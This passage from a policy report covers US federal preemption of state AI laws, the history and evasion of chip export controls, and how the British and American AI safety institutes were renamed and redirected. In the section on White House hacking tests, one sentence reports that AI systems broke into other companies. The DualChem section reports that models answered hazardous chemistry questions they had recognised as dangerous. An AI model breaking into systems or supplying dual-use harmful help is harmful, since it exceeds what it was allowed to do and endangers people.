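Much of the state laws' content would survive if the FRONTIER Act passed. California's SB 53 requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and the federal bill uses the same words. Both define catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The federal bill adds yearly audits and fines of up to $1 million a day per violation. For the largest developers, it adds licensed outside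 reviewers, and the Commerce Secretary could temporarily halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The state laws would lose most of their force, but the practice they copied from companies would become stricter. By this report's definitions, that practice would not be reversed, though California would lose the power to improve on it.

Anthropic's own proposal was milder. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act first and defend the order in court later. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws.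 Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The companies regulated by SB 53 comply with it but are unreliable defenders of it, because a company can sincerely support a state law and still prefer a single national one that it helped write.

None of these bills has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state laws, but they had published no text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Pierson's point about veto holders applies here, because state laws stay in force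 unless the House, the Senate and the president all agree to override them, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

The terms are also becoming more favorable to the states. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and on November 19 Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override state laws that are more protective. The July text would prevent California from shortening its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Trahan's revision would allow a shorter deadline if it were judged more protective, though it is not yet clear who would make that judgment.

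## Chip export controls and the interests that form around them

American export rules for AI chips also depend on counting operations, but they count how many a chip can perform per second rather than how many were used to train a model. They are much easier to rewrite than a state law on AI because one agency can change them overnight without a vote, as it has done repeatedly since October 2022. Yet the underlying policy, that China may not freely buy the best American chips, has survived a change of party in the White House, years of lobbying by Nvidia and a president's approval of some sales.

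### How an export control works

The legal authority for chip export controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of the annual defense bill. An earlier statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had mostly kept export controls going by renewing a declaration of national emergency every year. The 2018 act has no expiry date. It lets the Commerce Department list sensitive goods, require a license to export them and punish people who ship them without one, with up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations.

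The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. An exporter checks whether a chip fits a technical description on the control list, then where it is going, who will own it and how they will use it. If a license is required, the exporter applies, and officials judge the application by a published policy. For most advanced chips bound for China, that policy has been a *presumption of denial*, meaning officials normally refuse.

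TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would miss many sales. BIS therefore also claims authority over foreign-made chips whose makers used certain American software or equipment, and hardly anyone can make an advanced chip without them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue these rules without first publishing a draft for public comment, a step most agencies must take. Companies complained about this after the first chip rule. BIS (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

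The president alone has the formal power to revoke both the chip export controls and Biden's order on reporting large models. Trump revoked the order, but the chip controls have lasted more than four years. Since the formal power is the same in both cases, the difference is better explained by the security officials and members of Congress from both parties who came to treat the controls as their own policy and attack any president who loosens them.

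### Chips built to pass the test

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued on October 7, 2022, covered a chip only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to reach 4,800 on this score:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Counting bits makes scores comparable across kinds of arithmetic, because a chip can do short, imprecise calculations faster than long ones. Nvidia's A100, its main training chip at the time, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit numbers it does 624 trillion, which gives the same score. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 only just reaches the limits, which were evidently drawn to cover it.

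Nvidia then sold China the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It did the same with its next chip, the H100, selling China a version with slower links called the H800. The H100 and H800 both score about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Slow links hinder the training of large models, which uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But engineers can reduce the traffic, and the rule put no limit on speed within the chip. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, notes that Nvidia sold the H800 for nearly seven months before the government stopped it. According to CSIS (2025), another think tank, DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, after training an earlier model on A100s that it had stockpiled before the 2022 rule.

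The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the test on October 17, 2023. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* explains that the new test drops link speed and adds *performance density*, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A limit on the total score alone would invite companies to sell smaller chips for buyers to combine. Half of Nvidia's A100 would score only 2,496, but its density would still be about 6, and the new rule covers any chip that scores at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.

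The rule also created a second tier for somewhat weaker chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, a chip falls into this tier if it scores at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more. To sell such a chip to China, the exporter must notify BIS, which has 25 days to decide whether to require a license.

Nvidia's next Chinese product, the H20, scores 2,368 and has a density of 2.9, so it slipped under both limits of the second tier.

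| Nvidia chip | Score | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free to sell | Covered |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Free to sell | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free to sell | Free to sell |

ITIF (2025), a think tank that opposes many of the controls, calls the H20 comparable to the H100. The H20's memory is even faster than the H100's, but the chip does only 15 percent as much arithmetic. Arithmetic matters most in training, so the H20 was a poor chip for building a large model, but it was good for running one because fast memory matters most when a model is answering users. BIS missed this because it had measured only arithmetic.

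### Four years of revisions

| Date | What the government did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | Required licenses to send chips above both limits to China | Replaced by stricter limits in 2023 |
| October 17, 2023 | Added density, and required licenses for Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Still the basis of the system |
| January 15, 2025 | Set up worldwide licensing in three tiers, with caps for about 120 countries | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
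| April 2025 | Required licenses for the H20 | Promised to grant them in July |
| May 13, 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the January rule | Left the rule on the books for 18 months |
| January 15, 2026 | Began considering H200 sales to China case by case | Nvidia stopped shipping in November |
| November 16, 2026 | Restricted computing rented to Chinese companies, and shipments to five more countries | In force since November 19 |

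The January 2025 rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, was the most ambitious of these controls. It let close allies buy chips freely, blocked nearly all sales to countries such as China, and capped the number that about 120 other countries, including Israel, India and Singapore, could buy. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Most of its requirements would have taken effect on May 15, 2025. Nvidia strongly opposed the rule, ITIF argued that it would push the capped countries toward Chinese suppliers, and several of those countries protested.

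Two days before the deadline, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, a worldwide limit on American chips, and would replace it later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that the same announcement warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips, a Chinese substitute, could break American law.

No replacement followed for a year and a half. At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the press release. In May 2026 it concluded that the press release was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told its clients that the January rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to pursue violations, so a company that relied on the press release was taking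 a risk.

The worldwide rule is now *reversed*, but practice changed 18 months before the text did, and the leftover text confused people. Greenberg Traurig (2026) reports that 19 days after the audit decision, BIS had to clarify that the older license requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China had been in force all along.

### The H20 and H200 deals

The Trump administration imposed a license requirement on exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold chips. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia announced it would get the licenses. At the end of that month, Chinese regulators summoned the company over supposed security flaws in the chip. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

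In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect the following month. It covers chips that score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for chips, that a US laboratory has tested the shipment, and that China will get no more than half as many units of the product as American customers have received.

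The government collected its share as a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and under the deal they passed through the United States on their way to China, incurring a 25 percent import duty. The government probably chose this route because the 2018 act forbids charging a fee for considering a license application. The Congressional Research Service (2026) set out the arguments over whether the government can lawfully charge for licenses at all.

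An H200 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as an H20, and the new limit of 21,000 is more than four times the 2022 limit. But the chips China could buy in 2026 were further behind the best American ones than those it could buy in early 2023. The H800 matched the raw speed of Nvidia's newest processor at the time, while the H200 has about 40 percent of the speed of the newer Blackwell chips, which Trump left out of the deal.

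Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of US-approved AI chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia announced the halt on November 17 without giving a reason. By then Beijing had been holding back approval for large imports, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

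### Rented and smuggled chips

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one abroad. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export and repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia could therefore buy thousands of Nvidia's best chips and legally rent them to a company in Shenzhen.

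A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out this flaw, and BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. It then took three more years to act. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this an avoidable error, unless the delay had some benefit, such as sales for American companies. Meanwhile, data center owners in Southeast Asia spent billions of dollars on equipment, which gave them and their host governments a reason to oppose any change. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access.

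The November 16 rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is a partial answer. Exporters need a license if they know that a data center will provide Chinese-owned companies with chips whose scores total more than 12 million, or about 760 H200s. At the realistic training speed assumed earlier, this many chips would take around four months to train the base model of DeepSeek's R1. The limit applies to groups of linked data centers as well as single sites, but a company could get more chips by renting from several unconnected owners. Data centers already over the limit have 90 days to get a license.

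Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licenses too, because BIS sees a high risk that someone there will pass them on to China. American companies operating in those countries are exempt. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts are also exempt. The rule that introduced these licenses also formally rescinded most of the January 2025 rule, including its control on model weights. In less than two years, Singapore has gone from free trade to an unenforced cap, back to free trade, and then to licenses.

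Smuggling is harder to measure because successful shipments go unrecorded. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. On December 8, 2025, prosecutors announced a criminal case against a network accused of trying to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Trump said the same day that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

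In the largest known evasion of the controls, Huawei used shell companies to order more than two million processor dies from TSMC, according to IFP. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two of these dies, so the order could supply about a million 910Cs if every die worked.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is now at the center of the debate. It reportedly bought $12 billion of Nvidia chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), and investigators are asking whether some of them went to China. Megaspeed denies breaking any rules. Nvidia told senators that it had not found proof against the company, although Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect its shipments (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of diversion.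 On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, lists how many chips reached China, and how, among the questions still open after the hearing.

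To make the estimates easier to compare, the table multiplies rough numbers of chips by each chip's speed on 16-bit calculations. It counts every smuggled chip as an H100. The Huawei row uses the upper limit on 2025 production that a Commerce Department official gave Congress in June 2025.

| Source of chips | Number | Combined speed (operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| H20s that Nvidia sold legally in 2024 | About 1 million | 1.5 × 10^20 |
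| Smuggled chips in 2024, best guess | 140,000 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Huawei Ascend chips in 2025, US ceiling | 200,000 | 1.6 × 10^20 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | 600,000 | 5.9 × 10^20 |

The first three rows are about equal, but the errors are too large to make much of that. Huawei probably exceeded the ceiling because of the dies from TSMC. The last row, though, is so much larger that errors of this size hardly matter. Beijing has been holding back more computing power than smugglers and Huawei together were thought to supply in a year.

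### Nvidia, the agencies and Congress

Nvidia had an obvious stake in the controls because it earned about $17 billion in China, or 13 percent of its revenue, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Huang argued that if American companies left the market, Chinese ones would take it and eventually compete elsewhere, and that it was better for the world's developers to depend on American technology. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes him as saying that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country."

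The lobbying loosened the limits on chip sales but did not end the controls, and Nvidia never got permission to sell China its newest chips. The company helped defeat the worldwide rule and won licenses to sell China the H20 and then the H200. It also opposed the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers first. Congress left the proposal out of the defense bill in December 2025, but a similar condition appeared in the H200 rule a month later.

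Nvidia's influence then suffered from scandal. Huang resigned in November 2026 over reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang has said he does not believe she has such ties. The remote-access rule appeared within days. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Nvidia and Huang had been the main source of the argument for selling to China, and that policy was now moving toward tighter controls. Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and trade. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that security concerns were "making major changes in our marketplace," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23.

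The government was divided. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, four agencies favored blacklisting Megaspeed, while Commerce, the lead department on the question, did not. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) then made the unusual announcement that Treasury and the National Security Council had written the bureau's rule. Trump said of the two camps that "they both are acceptable."

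Both parties in Congress want tighter controls, though they blame different people. Warren asked why the government had allowed Nvidia to put profits ahead of security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wants the door to China "slammed shut." Lawmakers are considering two further bills. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check an exported chip's location. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip sales much as it reviews arms sales, adding a second real veto holder to the system.

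China can also retaliate against the controls. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and China soon announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October, both sides backed off. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) shelved the ownership rule for a year. Beijing has no formal say in American law, but it got a rule affecting thousands of Chinese companies suspended.

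### What held and what moved

The details of the controls have been unstable from the start. In four years BIS has used three technical tests and changed the list of countries at least three times. It has added exceptions for consumer chips, product recommendation systems and American-owned data centers. A company deciding where to build a data center can't rely on any of these staying the same for the decade or so the building will last.

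The principle of denying China the best chips is *entrenched*. It survived strong financial incentives, a president open to persuasion and two rounds of loosening. The H200 deal was the most serious test, but it still limited China to less advanced chips than American companies were buying. Both parties in Congress now defend that limit.

The 2018 act's durability is untested. Critics dispute how presidents have used it, such as to demand a share of sales, but nobody with a chance of success has tried to repeal it. Nvidia's lobbyists had no need to seek repeal, because the act allows a loose rule as easily as a strict one.

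The controls on chipmaking tools have been the most stable of the chip export controls, though they depend on other governments. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits. The Dutch government has not let it ship one to China since 2019, though China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Japan and the Netherlands added limits on older tools in 2023. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* judges that the ban on extreme ultraviolet machines should in principle prevent China from making chips of the two most advanced generations. It also finds weak points, since companies can keep trading through foreign subsidiaries, and a common EU policy would need all 27 members to agree.

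These controls on chipmaking machines are also *entrenched*, partly because the machines are harder to smuggle than finished chips. They come from a single supplier, are the size of a bus, and need constant service from the manufacturer. A smuggler can hide a server full of chips in a shipment of ordinary computers, but not one of these machines. China still has access to a good deal of technology, however. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists older chipmaking technology, open-source research and some licensed chips among the open channels.

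### Would lifting the controls bring Chinese buyers back?

Defenders and critics agree that the controls pushed Chinese companies toward Chinese chips. A member of Congress relayed a warning about this in comments on the first rule, and BIS answered that it shared the concern about controls that other countries don't match. Critics conclude that the United States should sell China more chips before the shift becomes permanent, which assumes that Chinese companies would return to American chips if they could.

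Many Chinese companies would probably choose Nvidia's chips if they could buy them freely. Chinese companies have smuggled Nvidia chips, rented them in Malaysia and bought H200s as soon as both governments allowed it. Several big internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Their engineers know CUDA, and domestic chips remain much weaker for training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom analyst, told the Global Times, a state newspaper that normally stresses China's progress, that the most advanced lithography machines are still a bottleneck (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Chinese toolmakers are also far behind in the equipment for high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs.

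The total capacity reported by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, is a poor guide to how many AI processors it can make. SMIC reported monthly capacity of about 1.12 million wafers in September 2026, 10 percent more than a year earlier. That figure covers every kind of chip, counted in units of an old wafer size, and most of the output goes into products like cars and appliances.

The opposite case starts with Beijing wanting its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up national investment funds in 2014, 2019 and 2024, the last about as large as the first two together. But the industry lacked customers, because Chinese companies with a free choice bought Nvidia chips. By Huang's account, Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. The controls gave Huawei and its rival Cambricon buyers, who have since adapted their software to the Chinese chips. Tao reports that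 a common open-source program for running models now supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. Lifting the controls would not undo that work, and Chinese chipmakers would lobby Beijing to protect the market they had gained.

Uncertainty gives even a company that prefers Nvidia a reason to hedge. Suppose that relying on Nvidia chips saves a company $100 million a year compared with using domestic ones, and that a sudden cutoff would cost it $400 million in hurried conversion. If *p* is the chance of a cutoff in a given year, relying on Nvidia pays only if

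100 > 400 × *p*

which means that *p* has to be below 25 percent. The supply of H20s or H200s to China stopped, or nearly stopped, three times between April 2025 and November 2026, and Beijing was responsible for at least one of the interruptions. A sensible company would buy Nvidia chips when it can and still prepare its software for Huawei's. It can do this cheaply by starting with inference, the running of finished models. Ma Jihua, another analyst Tao interviewed, expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up that shift.

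The H200 deal is the closest thing to an experiment, and it supports this second view. Washington lifted its restrictions for ten large companies, and Beijing imposed its own. This weakens the arguments of both sides in Washington. Nvidia's argument that selling chips would keep China dependent is weaker because Beijing evidently saw that dependence as a danger. The fear that approving sales would flood China with computing power is also weaker, at least while the chips stay in Hong Kong. But Beijing could release them at any time if its AI companies fell too far behind, and CNBC has reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could widen through 2027.

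Lifting the controls would therefore probably bring back purchases of chips for training fairly soon, if Beijing agreed, but not Nvidia's former near-monopoly. The United States cannot easily offer a more lasting change, because Chinese companies know that the 2018 act would allow the next president to restore the controls in a day.

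## Government AI institutes that changed purpose

When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, the duty to report large training runs lapsed. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had founded alongside the order, continued because the revocation did not end its employees' jobs, its funding from Congress or its signed agreements with AI companies. Its staff also knew how to test AI models, and the new administration soon wanted such testing.

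A public body such as an AI institute is harder to abolish than a policy but easier to redirect. The British and American institutes meet Mahoney and Thelen's two conditions for conversion, weak vetoes and wide discretion. The British one is a directorate of the technology ministry, and the American one is an office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. No statute lists either institute's tasks, so a minister can rewrite them in a press release, as both governments did in 2025.

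### From safety to security in Britain

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak relaunched the taskforce as the AI Safety Institute that November, at a summit at Bletchley Park. Its remit ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election.

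On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department, DSIT (2025), called this a "reset." Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name fitted the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute dropped work on bias and freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, run with the interior ministry, and closer ties to defense and cybersecurity agencies, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

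People disagreed about how much had changed. Kyle insisted that the work "won't change," and the government institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, saw a turn toward military uses.

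The institute's later work mostly supports Kyle. It still studies the danger that AI systems themselves might pose, which was the most distinctive part of its 2023 remit. On November 29, 2026, it wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. Burnham read the passage aloud to a committee of MPs the next day (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

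Some research on society also survived. The AI Security Institute published a large study in the journal *Science* on how chatbots persuade people. It also monitors open-weight models, a practice American officials recommended in 2024. In its tests of hacking ability, recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

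The government has also spent more on the institute. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised it an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute's existing budget is roughly £60 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart. If the new money is spread over three years, annual spending will rise by about two-thirds. The institute tests the most powerful models before release, but companies still take part by choice. This was a problem in its first months. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading laboratory to have given it anything close to early access.

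The British government's testing of AI models is *entrenched*, though its work on bias has ended. The testing survived a change of governing party, two further changes of direction, and a period in which ministers wanted to please American companies and a White House that disliked the word "safety."

### Three names in Washington

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the American institute the same week that Sunak announced the British one. The Longterm Wiki lists its three goals as advancing the science of testing, spreading good safety practices and coordinating the people working on them. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. Late that year it published results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it had tested jointly with the British institute.

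The new administration changed the US AI Safety Institute's tasks before renaming it. In February 2025 the institute's director left, and its staff did not travel with the US delegation to the Paris AI summit. In March, Wired reported that the institute's new instructions to outside research partners dropped "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and now asked them to reduce "ideological bias." On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025)).

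The center took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the fall of 2026. The federal government had by then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its own vocabulary, a change that some experts call more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The center still describes itself as industry's main contact in the government, in the same words as in 2025 except that "SI" replaces "AI."

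NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's current duties, which include voluntary agreements with developers and tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The center must also assess rival countries' models, look for hidden backdoors in them, and help protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The last duty resembles a trade negotiator's work, which few people would have expected a safety institute to do.

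| | UK at the start | UK in 2026 | US at the start | US in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | AI Safety Institute | CAISSI |
| Remit | All AI risks, from bias to loss of control | Serious risks with security implications | Testing science, safety guidance, coordination | Security tests, voluntary standards, rivals' models |
| Main work dropped | | Bias and freedom of speech | | Fairness and "responsible AI"; regular public reports on models |
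| Budget | £100 million for the original taskforce | About £60 million a year, with £120 million more promised | $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Company testing | Voluntary, patchy at first | Voluntary, before release | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well |

Observers disagreed from the start about whether the 2025 renaming created a new institution. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the change as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. In a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission" and credited support from both parties and from industry.

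MacKenzie was right about the contracts. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, announced a research agreement with the institute in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked Biden's order. The agreement continued while the institute was renamed twice, and in October 2026 it produced its first benchmark, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The roughly 30 leading models that Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they had recognized that a question could be dangerous (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

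In 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let the center test their models before and after release, and the center renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directions (CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The center has also agreed to evaluate models that federal agencies are considering buying, which gives officials of any party a practical reason to keep the center.

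Carvao was right about accountability. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes a center with no permanent leader. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Members of Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform. The center's $10 million a year is about 7 percent of the $140 million that a single training run of 10^26 operations would cost at the rates used earlier.

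The center still publishes its methods but no longer publishes results for American models, so the AP story's statement that it has stopped publishing its research is too broad. On November 24, it released draft guidance on measuring *uplift*, the help a model gives someone beyond what they could do without it, and invited comments until February 22, 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). The evaluations it published in 2025 and 2026 include three of Chinese models that anyone could already download, two of DeepSeek models and one of a Z.ai model.

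In August the White House finalized its own voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their systems had broken into other companies (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). By September it had not published the testing framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government, which then declined to produce the key ones (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

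The American institute therefore counts as *kept in form only*. Its founders meant it to help the public and the wider field judge whether models were safe, but its findings about American models now go mainly to the government and the companies. This classification is less clear-cut than the one for Anthropic's scaling policy, because the center can now test more companies' models than it could in 2024.

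The House discussion draft of June 2026 would give the center a firmer legal basis by writing it into statute. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) summarizes this and related provisions as codifying existing programs. Two bills with the same aim cleared committees in 2024 but went no further, although more than 60 companies and other organizations had urged Congress to act.

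### Summits without safety in the title

The summits that began at Bletchley still take place. Each host chooses its own theme, and there is no permanent secretariat to defend the original one.

| Host and date | Title | Who held out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Nobody; 28 countries and the EU signed, including the US and China |
| Seoul, South Korea, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement |
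| Paris, France, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | The US and the UK |
| New Delhi, India, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Neither the US, the UK nor China |

The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusion to safety as themes, but companies also promised there to publish safety frameworks. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance opened his speech by saying he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain joined the US in refusing to sign the Paris statement, but for a different reason, complaining that it offered too little on national security and global governance. Kyle renamed the institute three days after that summit closed. The US and Britain both signed the New Delhi declaration, but it was voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits, so it committed them to little.

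The summits are *kept in form only*. The staff hired for the first one, at Bletchley, still work on its subject, but the summits have moved away from it. Burnham is now trying to restart the Bletchley discussion in the G20, the group of large economies whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027. He wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" that would keep humans in control of AI. He has asked the British institute to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and has offered its expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

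The institutes' international network changed in the same way. Ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Technical staff can cooperate on how to measure a model even when their ministers disagree about the purpose of the measurements. NIST lists the network's recent publication of key practices and open questions in measurement, as well as joint work between the American and British institutes.

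### A voluntary framework in state law

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, under a law Congress passed in 2020. It is a voluntary guide for any organization that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (identify what could go wrong), measure and manage. In July 2024 NIST added a companion on generative AI, which Biden had requested in an executive order.

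Several states have since written the framework into law:

- Texas gives companies a defense under its 2025 AI act if they substantially comply with the latest version of the generative AI companion or a comparable framework.
- Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law tells operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to consider the latest version of the framework, or a similar standard, in their risk policies.
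- Colorado's 2024 act offered a similar defense, but the state replaced the act before it took effect.

A document that Biden ordered now protects companies in a Republican-run state, and the compute threshold from the same order also survives in state law.

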